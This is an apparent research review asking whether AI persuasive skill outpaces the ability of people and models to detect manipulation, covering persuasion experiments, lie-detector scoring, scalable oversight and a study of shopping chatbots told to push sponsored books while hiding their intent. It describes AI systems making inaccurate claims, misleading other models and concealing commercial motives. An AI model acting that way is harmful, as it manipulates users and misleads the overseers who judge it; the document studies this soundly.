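# Does AI skill at persuasion outpace skill at detecting manipulation?

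## What persuasion, manipulation and detection mean, and how each is measured

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence, today mostly chatbots built on large language models, to change what people believe or do. The best systems are now more persuasive than skilled humans in text conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI systems moved opinion 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers, on a 100-point scale. More persuasive AI does limited damage if its audience can tell sound arguments from misleading ones. The question is whether people, AI models, and people assisted by models are getting better at recognising misleading arguments as fast as AI is getting better at producing them. The answer matters for public debate and for AI development,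 because companies train and test their models using the judgments of people and other models, and this fails if a model can mislead its judges. The same concern applies to scalable oversight, the methods by which weaker judges, human or AI, supervise more capable systems. In one such method, debate, two AIs argue for opposite answers before a weaker judge.

### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

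Most of the vocabulary comes from researchers at Google DeepMind. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) defines persuasion as communication that changes what someone believes or does, by fair or unfair means. It treats coercion, which works by threats, and exploitation, which takes unjust advantage of someone's circumstances, as separate forms of influence. Rational persuasion, the fair kind, relies on relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence. Manipulation is persuasion that works by bypassing or impairing the target's reasoning, for instance by playing on a cognitive bias or misrepresenting the facts.

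Deception is a special case of manipulation, in which the persuader deliberately causes a false belief. Much manipulation involves no deception. For example, someone can use a friend's guilt to extract a favour without saying anything untrue. A chatbot that gets a statistic wrong by accident misinforms its user but does not deceive them. This distinction matters when interpreting the evidence because many experiments count inaccurate claims, which a fact-checker can verify, without measuring intent.

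Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) made this scheme measurable in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* by dividing the harm into two kinds. Process harm lies in the attempt to manipulate, whether or not it works. They estimate it by counting how often a model's replies contain any of eight manipulative cues, such as appeals to guilt or false urgency. Outcome harm lies in what the target ends up believing or doing. In their experiments, more cues did not reliably lead to more persuasion.

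Rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice, as El-Sayed and colleagues admit. They give the example of a fitness coach who cites good evidence on exercise and shames the client's body in the same conversation. An experiment that measures only how much the client was persuaded cannot separate the effect of the evidence from the effect of the shaming. A large persuasive effect therefore does not prove that anyone was fooled, since some of it may be people learning things.

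### Detection and resistance

In this report, detection means telling manipulative or deceptive communication from honest communication. Resistance means not being moved by a misleading message, whether or not one recognises it as misleading. Being able to detect manipulation may not make someone resistant to it.

Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested that assumption with a fabricated video of a fictional local official confessing to a bribe. In their first experiment, 75 people watched the video after a warning that it was a deepfake, and 52 of them agreed that it was. Of those 52, 28 still judged the official guilty because of what he said in it, compared with 12 of the 100 people in a control group who saw a version with the incriminating words drowned out. Clark and Lewandowsky cannot rule out that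 some viewers were judging the story rather than the evidence, since the whole scenario was fictional.

In their second experiment, viewers showed the opposite combination, becoming more resistant to a deepfake without becoming better at detecting it. A general reminder that deepfakes exist had no measurable effect on whether they thought the video they watched was fake, but it lowered their ratings of the official's guilt from 2.14 to 0.73 on a scale from −3 to 3. The reminder also made people doubt true testimony, lowering ratings from 2.18 to 1.49 among those who watched a genuine recording.

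AI models show a similar split. In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) gave six frontier models practical tasks, such as picking the best deal from a set of online listings that included a scam, while a second model offered advice. Malicious advice cut the models' success rate by 40.6 percentage points on average. Yet when the researchers asked the same models to rate the recommended action from −1 to 1, the ratings averaged −0.47 for malicious advice and 0.54 for good advice. The models could tell the difference when asked, but often acted as if they couldn't while doing the tasks.

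### How a persuasion experiment works

The 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues show the standard design. Participants first rated their agreement with a UK policy stance from 0 to 100. Software then assigned them at random to a text conversation with an AI persuader, a human persuader, or, in the control group, a chatbot that discussed a neutral, non-political topic. The persuasive conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. Afterwards everyone rated the same stance again. The persuasive effect is a subtraction:

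persuasive effect = average agreement after persuasion − average agreement in the control group

If the averages are 62 and 50, the effect is 12 percentage points. The control group is needed because people's answers drift when a researcher asks the same question twice, and because any friendly chat might shift them a little. Random assignment makes the groups alike at the start, so subtracting one average from the other removes the drift. Adjusting for each person's initial rating makes the estimate more precise.

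An average effect of 12 points could mean that everyone shifted by 12 points, or that a minority shifted much further and the rest didn't move. The size of an effect also depends on the control. Akbulut and colleagues compared their chatbot with information cards that already argued for one side, so their results measure what the AI added to one-sided information. They also report those results as odds ratios, so they can't be compared directly with an effect that Hackenburg and colleagues measured against small talk. When Hackenburg and colleagues went back to their participants five to ten months later, an AI effect of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9.

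Persuasion can be measured by changes in people's stated opinions or in their actions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that a conversation with a persuasive AI made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition. That figure is a difference in the share of people who signed, so it can't be compared directly with points on an agreement scale. Across the experiments, the AI's effects on attitudes and behaviour were uncorrelated. Prompts that told the AI to supply information about the issue were relatively effective at changing attitudes but no better than other prompts at getting signatures. Forecasting votes or purchases therefore requires data on those behaviours, not just on stated agreement.

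### How a detector is scored

A detector can be a person, an AI model or a program. A lie detector for AI, for example, uses a model's answers or internal activity to estimate whether the model believes what it says. Any detector can miss a deceptive case or flag an honest one. The true positive rate is the share of deceptive cases that it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of honest cases that it flags. Both rates are needed to judge a detector, because one that flags everything catches every deceptive case but also flags every honest one.

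Most automatic detectors give each case a score and flag those above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more deception but also flags more honest speakers. To compare detectors without fixing a threshold, researchers use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the detector scores a random deceptive case above a random honest one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), a study of lie detection in language models, uses AUROC for this reason but acknowledges that real deployment needs strict limits on false positives.

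To see why that caveat is serious, suppose 5% of honest messages score above every manipulative message, and the other 95% score below all of them. The AUROC is then 0.95, which sounds excellent, but any threshold that catches even one manipulative message also flags at least 5% of the honest ones. Something similar happens with real detectors. *ARB* (2026), a benchmark for programs that spot AI-written text, warns that a detector can have a respectable AUROC yet catch almost nothing when its false positive rate is held to 1%.

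How much a given false positive rate hurts depends on the base rate, the share of all messages that are in fact manipulative. Take 1,000,000 messages, of which 1%, or 10,000, are manipulative. A detector with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5% catches 9,000 of them. It also flags 5% of the 990,000 honest messages, which is 49,500. Of its 58,500 flags, about 15% are right. The same detector does very differently at other base rates:

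| Base rate | Manipulative messages caught | Honest messages flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450,000 | 25,000 | 95% |
| 10% | 90,000 | 45,000 | 67% |
| 1% | 9,000 | 49,500 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 900 | 49,950 | 2% |

Many laboratory tests use roughly equal numbers of honest and deceptive cases, as in the top row. At a base rate of 1%, the false positive rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.9% for half the flags to be right.

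Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for systems that detect computer break-ins, because break-ins are rare among the events they inspect. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia (2026), in *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection*, apply the same reasoning to academic publishers looking for forbidden uses of AI. In their example, 1% of authors break the rules, and a detector that is strong by current standards produces 160 correct flags and 198 false ones.

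All these scores depend on having correct labels to compare against, and labels for manipulation are unreliable. Akbulut and colleagues used a language model to find manipulative cues in conversations and checked its judgments against human labels. The model matched the labels 94.8% of the time on clear cases and 57.3% of the time on a harder set labelled by ordinary raters. On a small sample from the harder set, experts barely agreed with the model and agreed with the ordinary raters no more than expected by chance. Low accuracy on the harder set may therefore reflect uncertainty about what counts as manipulation as much as the detector's errors.

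Detection is even harder to measure when the deceiver is an AI model. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, meaning a systematic attempt to cause a false belief to achieve something. A dog that whines at the door to get into the garden may intend to mislead its owner, or may only have learned that whining gets the door opened. It is similarly unclear whether a language model told to play a dishonest character intends to mislead anyone. Researchers can avoid the question of motive by testing for lies, meaning statements the model believes are false, but they still need to know what the model believes. A high score on such tests shows that a detector can recognise the kinds of dishonesty researchers know how to stage.

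### Three senses of "outpace"

The claim that persuasion outpaces detection could mean that current persuaders mislead current detectors more often than not, or often enough to matter. This is the simplest version to test, but the answer can become outdated when the next model is released.

The question could also be about how fast each skill improves as models get larger. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) estimated that the persuasive effect rises by 1.59 points for every tenfold increase in the computation used to train a model. The corresponding figure for detection would be the gain in some detection score over the same increase. Detection may keep up if the detector is also a larger model, but if it is an unaided human, the capability gap (the difference in general ability between the system being judged and its judge)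 widens with each generation of models.

The claim could also be about the time and effort that detection takes. The AI persuaders in the 2026 experiments replied in under a second and made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation. A reader who spent two minutes checking each claim would need about 75 minutes to check a 14-minute conversation. Persuasion can outpace detection in this sense even where detection is accurate and improving, because nobody runs the check. Fast automated checking would narrow this gap, provided the checker is reliable.

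### Comparing unlike units

Points of attitude change can't be converted into detection scores, because they measure how far a group of people moved, while detection scores measure how well a judge sorted a set of messages. Suppose that over a year the persuasive effect of the best model rises from 8 points to 12, and the AUROC of the best detector rises from 0.95 to 0.97. The persuasive effect has grown by 50% and the AUROC by about 2%, but the gap between the AUROC and a perfect score of 1 has shrunk by 40%. Without a common measure, there is no answer to which side improved faster. Better detection also might not reduce the 12 points at all, since some of them may come from honest argument.

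Some studies avoid this problem, for example by measuring persuasion and suspicion in the same people. Hackenburg and colleagues did so in 2026 and found almost no correlation (0.05, where 0 is none and 1 is perfect) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and the listener's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. This is evidence about detection, though inaccurate claims need not be deliberate lies.

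Another method is to measure good and bad influence on the same outcome, as Robinson and colleagues did with their advisers. Good advice raised the models' success rate by 19.9 percentage points, and malicious advice lowered it by 40.6. The two effects are in the same units, but the models started at roughly 71%, so good advice could add at most about 29 points, while malicious advice could take away about 71.

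A single number can also measure deception and detection together. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports an "undetected deception rate", the share of a model's responses that are both deceptive and unflagged. This is close to what a developer wants to know, but the rate falls whether the model lies less or the detector catches more, so it cannot show which of them changed.

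The most direct method is a contest. In *RogueAI* (2026), a human judge questions two models, one of which has been instructed to deceive, and tries to identify the deceiver. *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* (2025) has language models play a small version of the party game Mafia and scores them separately as deceivers and as detectors. Wins and losses measure both skills on the same scale, and can be used to calculate Elo ratings, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts who wins. A contest cannot show absolute progress, because if the deceiver and the judge improve equally, their win rates stay the same. The results can also be sensitive to the set-up. In the Mafia games, the models' scores as deceivers correlated at only about 0.5 with their scores under a rewritten prompt.

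## How AI persuasive skill grows and where it comes from

Most of the evidence on what makes AI persuasive comes from three sets of experiments led by Kobi Hackenburg of the University of Oxford. The first tested short written messages in 2024, the second tested conversations with 19 language models in 2024 and 2025, and the third pitted AI against skilled humans in 2025 and 2026. All three measured persuasion in the same units, so their results are roughly comparable, though the participants, topics and control groups differed.

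### Larger models

In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 24 language models write 720 messages on 10 US policy issues. They then asked 25,982 US adults for their opinion on one of the issues. Some had just read a message by a model, others had read one by human researchers, and a control group had read nothing. They gave all the open models the same training in following instructions, so that differences between those models would mostly reflect size.

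*Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion*, a 2024 preprint, found that a model's persuasiveness rose with the logarithm of its parameter count, the number of adjustable values inside it. Each one-unit rise in the natural logarithm added 1.26 points. A tenfold increase in parameters raises the logarithm by about 2.3, and so adds about 2.9 points. Going from 10 billion to 100 billion parameters therefore adds as much as going from 1 billion to 10 billion.

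Among the largest models, even that gain was hard to see. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, then among the best models available, were not significantly more persuasive than a model with 7 billion parameters. The researchers assumed that both had at least 300 billion, and at that size the fitted line predicts a lead of nearly 5 points. They suspected that the best models had reached a ceiling. When they scored each message for whether it was coherent, stayed on topic and argued for the assigned side, the small models often failed and the best models had perfect scores. Once they adjusted for this score, size no longer predicted persuasiveness. On this account, larger models had been more persuasive mostly because they were better at producing a usable message, and the best models could not improve on that any further. The researchers didn't plan this analysis in advance, and they caution that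 an experiment of this kind can't firmly establish why size mattered.

Models have more room to improve at persuasion in conversation than in single messages. Between December 2024 and May 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues had 76,977 UK adults talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. A 200-word message by GPT-4.5 moved opinion 6.9 points, and a conversation with the same model moved it 3.6 points further. These experiments produced the estimate of a 1.59-point gain for every tenfold increase in training computation. The gain was slightly larger, at 1.83 points, among models that the researchers had trained for conversation themselves, using the same method for each.

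Among models in the form their developers released, the slope was only 0.32 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.18 to 1.85. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o had an effect of 11.8 points, compared with 10.5 for GPT-4.5 and 9.1 for Grok 3, although both of those models were probably much larger. Size still helps when everything else is equal, but differences in how developers train their models can outweigh it.

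### Training, prompts and personalisation

The researchers believe the August 2024 and March 2025 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o differed only in post-training, the stage in which a developer shapes how an already trained model behaves. In a direct comparison, the newer version was 3.5 points more persuasive, slightly more than the fitted line predicts for a hundredfold increase in computation.

Hackenburg and colleagues also trained models specifically to persuade, using two methods. Training them to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations had no detectable effect. Adding a reward model did make them more persuasive. This second model was trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would shift the listener's view. At each turn the persuader drafted at least 12 replies, and the reward model picked the one it scored highest.

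Using a reward model to choose among drafts helped open models much more than commercial ones. The researchers suggest that a commercial model's drafts resemble one another, so the reward model has less to choose between. The method raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download, from about 6 points to about 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Restricting access to the largest models would therefore not stop a modestly funded campaign from using persuasive AI.

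The models' instructions also affected how persuasive they were. The researchers gave the models one of eight prompts at random, and the most effective told them to supply facts and evidence. Two techniques that campaigners rate highly did worse than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as possible: moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which draws out the listener's experiences. Personalisation had little effect. Giving models the listener's age, gender, party and initial reasons, or training them on such data, never added more than a point.

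| Change | Effect before the change (points) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the training computation | 10.6 | 1.59 |
| A hundred times the training computation | 10.6 | 3.19 |
| Newer post-training of GPT-4o | 8.6 | 3.50 |
| Reward model, open models | 7.3 | 2.32 |
| Reward model, commercial models | 9.8 | 0.63 |
| Prompt to supply information | 8.3 | 2.29 |
| Personalisation | 8.5 | 0.43 |

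The gains in the table can't be added together, because each comes from a different comparison. To estimate the combined effect, the researchers identified the most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training in one part of the data and measured their effect in another. The combined effect was 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition. Among people who were initially opposed, it was 26.1 points.

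### The cost in accuracy

An automatic fact-checker, whose ratings agreed well with those of professionals, judged 81% of 466,769 claims in these conversations to be more accurate than not. But several of the changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. GPT-4o's claims were accurate 62% of the time when its prompt called for information and 78% otherwise. The share of accurate claims was about 12.5 percentage points lower for the March 2025 version than for the less persuasive version it replaced. Using the reward model lowered open models' accuracy by 2.2 percentage points, while imitation training, which did not make them more persuasive, raised it by 4.9.

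Hackenburg and colleagues found little sign that falsehoods persuade better than truths. When they told one model to make up information, it made slightly more inaccurate claims and was, if anything, slightly less persuasive. The number of inaccurate claims also did not predict persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. Inaccuracy looks more like a by-product of telling a model to produce one factual claim after another, because it may run out of accurate ones.

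The trade-off isn't inevitable either. Among the uniformly trained models, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. In the 2026 contests with skilled humans, some AI models were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate.

Even so, the number of false claims in a conversation can rise steeply. In the average condition of the 2025 experiments, models made 5.6 claims per conversation, of which 16%, or about one, were inaccurate. In the most persuasive conditions, they made 22.5 claims, of which 30%, or nearly seven, were inaccurate. The next section discusses how many of these a listener would notice.

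### AI against skilled humans

The 2025 experiments compared AI models with one another. For the contests, Hackenburg and colleagues recruited several kinds of human persuader and ran 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people between October 2025 and May 2026. In the contests over political opinion, the AI persuaders, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, were all instructed to rely on information, the approach that had worked best before. The people they were trying to persuade didn't know whether their partner was a human or a machine.

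| Human persuaders | Number | Their persuasive effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The researchers took care to give the humans a fair chance. The tournament winners were roughly the top tenth of 1,154 online workers who had competed over four rounds. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics themselves, and the researchers paid them for about eight hours of research. The best performers could win up to £1,000. Still, no human persuader had an estimated effect above the AI average. Among people who initially opposed the assigned position, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to humans, depending on the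 group of persuaders.

A further experiment tested whether AI's lead over human persuaders extended to charitable donations. Each participant had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 or a professional canvasser. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the same charity in earlier years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. Most of the AI's advantage came from larger gifts, although it also got more people to give something. The researchers acknowledge that the AI's effect on large or regular donations may be different.

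The contests were also all in text, between strangers, on a platform that suited the AI. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep out machine-written text, and the human persuaders could not type while waiting for a reply. They may have been slower than a campaigner with prepared answers. This would matter because much of the AI's lead seems to have come from speed rather than better arguments.

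### Coaching the humans and slowing the AI

In a second round, Hackenburg and colleagues tried to close the gap from both sides. They invited 43 of the debaters back and gave each two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. The debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions and see how far each of their past conversations had shifted the listener. They could also look up what the AI would have written in their place at any point in an old transcript.

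The debaters applied some of this. They wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more checkable claims per conversation. But their persuasive effect rose by only about 1 point, which could be due to chance, and they were still 4.1 points behind the AI in the same round.

The researchers then made the AI write shorter messages and reply more slowly. Without these limits, it had written 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters had averaged 54 words and taken about 95 seconds. The restricted AI wrote about 55 words per message and waited about 92 seconds before each reply. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

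This is the best evidence on where the AI's advantage comes from, because the researchers assigned the restriction at random. When limited to the debaters' pace and length, the AI was no more persuasive than they were after coaching. Once the restriction reduced its throughput (the amount of text it could deliver in the time), it had no detectable advantage in rhetoric or in reading people. However, the test restricted speed and length together, so it can't show which mattered more. The restricted AI also had longer conversations than the coached debaters, 6.4 turns against 4.7, so throughput wasn't perfectly matched.

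### The number of claims

Hackenburg and colleagues think throughput aids persuasion by letting the AI make more checkable claims in a conversation. The restriction cut the AI's claims from about 37 to about 12. Across the 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims, on a logarithmic scale, accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers detected no difference in persuasive effect between humans and AI.

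Listeners' ratings of their partners fit this account. They rated the restricted AI about 12 points lower than the unrestricted one for the strength of its arguments and for how much they had learned. Ratings for enjoyment and for feeling understood fell by about half as much. The account also fits the 2025 experiments, in which prompts that produced more claims also produced more persuasion, at about 0.3 points per extra claim.

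This evidence doesn't prove that the claims themselves persuade people, because nobody assigned the number of claims at random. The groups that made more claims also wrote more, replied faster and in some cases used different models, and 13 averages are too few to separate these influences. The length restriction also changed several things at once. The AI's word count fell by about four-fifths but its number of claims fell by only two-thirds, so its shorter messages contained more claims per word. Similarly, in *Just the Facts* (2026), an experiment on conspiracy beliefs, asking the AI to be concise cut its words by 52% but its claims by only about a third.

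The number of claims alone does not seem to explain one result from the coaching round. The debaters' 54% increase was about 1.6 extra claims, which implies that they went from roughly 3 claims per conversation to between 4 and 5. They then tied with an AI that was making about 12. Their claims were more effective on average, perhaps because they chose their points better or because later claims add less than earlier ones. There is some evidence that later claims add less. If each extra claim were worth 0.3 points, the unrestricted AI's 25 additional claims should have given it a lead of about 7.5 points over the restricted one, but it led by 4.2.

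If more claims do cause more persuasion, Hackenburg and colleagues see several possible reasons. Each claim may add a little weight to the case, or more claims may make it likelier that listeners hear the one argument that appeals to them. The number of claims may also impress people who don't examine any of them closely. That last possibility matters for manipulation because those people would be responding to quantity rather than to reasons. It isn't clear from the experiments which listeners did this and which changed their minds because they learned relevant facts. Accurate claims alone accounted for 75% of the variation in persuasion, compared with 89% for all claims, which suggests that listeners gave some credit for inaccurate ones.

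### How long the effect lasts

A month after the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained. Five to ten months after the contests, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about 14% of its original size. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. In a new round of donations four and a half months after the first, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect.

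Psychologists have often found that opinions people adopt without much thought fade faster than opinions they reasoned their way to. If the AI had merely overwhelmed its listeners, its effect might have faded faster than that of the slower human persuaders, but it didn't. This is only slightly reassuring, because both effects had almost disappeared. The decay also limits what a single conversation can do to public opinion, but none of these experiments tested a chatbot that people talk to every day.

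### Evidence that AI is no better than people

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) found effectively no difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans, which seems to contradict the contests. It pooled 12 comparisons from seven studies with 17,422 participants, and the overall difference was 0.02 standard deviations in the AI's favour.

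The age of the studies explains much of the apparent conflict. Hölbling and colleagues stopped searching for studies in May 2025. Five of their 12 comparisons used versions of GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and none used a model newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In seven of the 12, people read a single message rather than having a conversation. Hackenburg's 2024 experiment also found AI and human messages about equally persuasive, so one would expect parity from this mix of older models and single messages.

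The results also varied widely between studies. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) attributes most of this variation to the AI model, the format and the topic. That is plausible, but the meta-analysis supports it only weakly. None of those factors was statistically significant on its own. Together they accounted for 82% of the variation, but a statistical model with several factors can easily fit 12 data points. The case that AI has pulled ahead rests on the later experiments, which compared the two directly.

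### Models persuading models

Because experiments with people are slow and expensive, many researchers have models try to persuade other models. In these tests, larger models are often no better at persuading. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a risk report covering ten recent models, includes a test in which models tried to influence how another model voted. Seed-OSS, with 36 billion parameters, succeeded 91.7% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 77.4% and GPT-5.2 65.3%. In the report's 2025 edition, small models also matched or beat much larger ones. *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025) paired Qwen models of different sizes and found that the persuader's size made little difference, while the target's size mattered much more.

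These results deserve less weight than the experiments on people, partly because the rankings are unstable. In the 2026 risk report, Doubao Seed 1.8 had the highest success rate in the voting test and the lowest in a test of reversing the target's attitude. The report also summarises earlier experiments in which more capable models were clearly more persuasive to human participants, the opposite of the result with simulated targets.

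The likely reason is that models are too easy to persuade. If almost any argument works on the target, a better persuader can't score much higher than a worse one. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) compared two targets played by language models with one that updated its beliefs by explicit rules of probability. Trivial arguments moved both language models but not the rule-based target. The ranking of the persuaders also changed with the target, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did much worse against the rule-based one. The scores may also partly measure whether a model is willing to manipulate, which could be one reason for GPT-5.2's low results.

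Simulated targets are more useful for testing whether training helps, since the same target can be used before and after training. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) used reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for success, to train a model with 3 billion parameters to persuade another model. The trained model became much more persuasive, including towards models it wasn't trained against, but remained well behind frontier models. This agrees with the results from human targets, where training could make a small model much more persuasive but size still mattered.

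### What is likely to keep growing

Scale alone seems unlikely to make models suddenly much more persuasive. If the trend in conversations holds, a model trained with ten times the computation would move opinion about 12 points, compared with between 10 and 11 for current models, and each further step would require another tenfold increase. Scale may add almost nothing to the persuasiveness of single messages.

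Gains in persuasiveness from post-training are harder to forecast because they don't follow a smooth curve. GPT-4o's persuasiveness rose more in seven months than would be expected from a hundredfold increase in computation. A developer might produce a similar gain while improving a model for other purposes, and anyone with enough records of successful persuasive conversations could aim for one deliberately. The reward model in the 2025 experiments could only choose between replies to a single prompt, so a less restricted method could probably do better.

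The AI's lead over expert humans comes largely from how much it can say in a given time, which has limits. A model that already replies in under a second can't usefully get faster, and people can read only so much in 15 minutes. But the number of claims in each message can still rise. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a newer model made 2.01 checkable claims per message, compared with 0.70 in the 2025 experiments, with the same persuasion prompt and some of the same issues. The newer model is the obvious explanation, although the study wasn't designed to test it.

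There is little evidence on how quickly AI persuasive skill is growing. The best model in the 2025 experiments had an effect of 11.8 points, and the AI persuaders in the contests averaged about 13, but the contests used longer conversations and different prompts and topics. Linch (2026) argues in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* that researchers understand AI's persuasive ability much less well than its ability in mathematics or cybersecurity. Developers have released several stronger models since the contests ended in May 2026. If those models are more persuasive, the results so far suggest it will be mainly because they make more claims, which would also give people more to check.

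## Whether unaided people notice that an AI is misleading them

In the most persuasive conditions of the 2025 experiments, listeners heard nearly seven inaccurate claims in one conversation, so they had several chances to become suspicious. Few experiments directly test whether people notice when an AI misleads them, but psychologists have much more evidence on how well people spot lies told by other people.

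### Lies told by people

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined 206 studies in which 24,483 people judged whether others were lying. In a typical experiment, volunteers made true and false statements, and strangers classified each one as a truth or a lie. About half the statements were lies, so guessing would give 50% accuracy, and the judges averaged 54%.

People correctly identified 47% of the lies and 61% of the truths. As a lie detector, the average person therefore has a true positive rate of 47% and a false positive rate of 39%. Randomly calling 43% of statements lies would make both rates 43%, so listening to the speaker raises the true positive rate and lowers the false positive rate by about four percentage points each. People also tend towards belief, accepting about 56% of statements as true. Bond and DePaulo suspect that this tendency is stronger in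 everyday life, where nobody asks people to consider whether each statement is a lie.

In 20 direct comparisons, police officers, judges, psychiatrists and other professionals with experience of dealing with liars were no more accurate at detecting lies than other people. Some prior exposure to the speaker raised accuracy only from 52% to 56%. Reviews from 1980 and 2000 both put average accuracy at about 57%, so there is no sign that people improved over those decades.

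These experiments leave out much of what people normally use to catch liars. The judges had to decide on the spot, without checking anything, and usually didn't know what the speaker stood to gain. When people describe how they discovered a real lie, they rarely mention the liar's behaviour at the time. They say they learned the truth days, weeks or months later, from physical evidence or from someone else. The 54% figure therefore measures how well people can judge a speaker's words and manner, and probably understates how well they can detect lies when they have time and evidence.

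Unlike the judges, a chatbot's user can pause and look something up. Not seeing a face makes little difference, because the judges were about 53% accurate with sound alone and 54% with pictures as well. But one of the signs people rely on may be useless against AI. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011), another meta-analysis, found that people strongly associate lying with seeming incompetent (a correlation of 0.59). Current chatbots write fluent, organised prose whether or not their claims are true, so they will rarely arouse suspicion this way.

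### False claims by AI persuaders

In the contests between AI and skilled humans, Hackenburg and colleagues found that listeners' suspicion that their partner had lied was barely correlated (r = 0.05) with the share of claims that an automatic fact-checker judged inaccurate. Differences in accuracy accounted for only about a quarter of 1% of the variation in suspicion. Listeners' feeling that they had learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

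This result is better evidence of whether people detect falsehoods than the size of the persuasive effect is. People who spot every falsehood may still change their minds for good reasons, and others may miss them all but be too stubborn or bored to change their minds. If listeners were noticing inaccuracy, their suspicion should have risen with the share of false claims, whether or not their opinions changed.

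A correlation near zero can also come from poor measurement. The fact-checker made some mistakes, and if most listeners gave their partner a low score for lying, there was little variation for accuracy to explain. A listener might also have noticed a wrong figure but taken it for an honest mistake, which a question about lying wouldn't record. The correlation therefore doesn't measure how many of the seven false claims a listener would spot, but it does show that people who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly any more suspicious of the person or machine making them.

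### Hidden advertising by a shopping assistant

An experiment on sponsored recommendations gives a more direct measure, because the researchers knew what the AI was meant to do. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 frequent e-book readers choose a book to receive from a real catalogue. They randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Some participants used an ordinary search engine, and the others talked to a shopping assistant powered by one of five frontier models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

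Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias or promotion and, if so, which products the system had favoured. The detection score is the share of the products they named that were sponsored, and anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Average detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books ranked higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
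| Chatbot, sponsored books shown first but described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |

Most people scored zero because they noticed no bias. Only 22.3% of those who talked to the openly persuasive chatbot reported any, but 80.1% of the products they named were sponsored, so their suspicions were usually correct. When the chatbot hid its intent, 14.6% reported bias, and 68.0% of the products they named were sponsored.

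Hiding the intent also made the chatbot less persuasive. Sales were 41 percentage points above the 20% expected by chance with the openly persuasive version, and 21 points above it with the concealed version. Concealment roughly halved both the detection score and the extra sales. The concealed version may have been harder to notice partly because it promoted products less forcefully.

The labels roughly doubled the detection score but had little effect on what people chose. The fall from 61.2% to 55.5% could be due to chance. A score of 35.1% is surprisingly low for people who had read a warning and could see the labels. Salvi and colleagues suggest that participants may not have thought of sponsorship when asked whether the chatbot was biased. If so, more than 35% knew that the assistant was promoting certain books, which makes it more surprising that the labels had so little effect on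 their choices.

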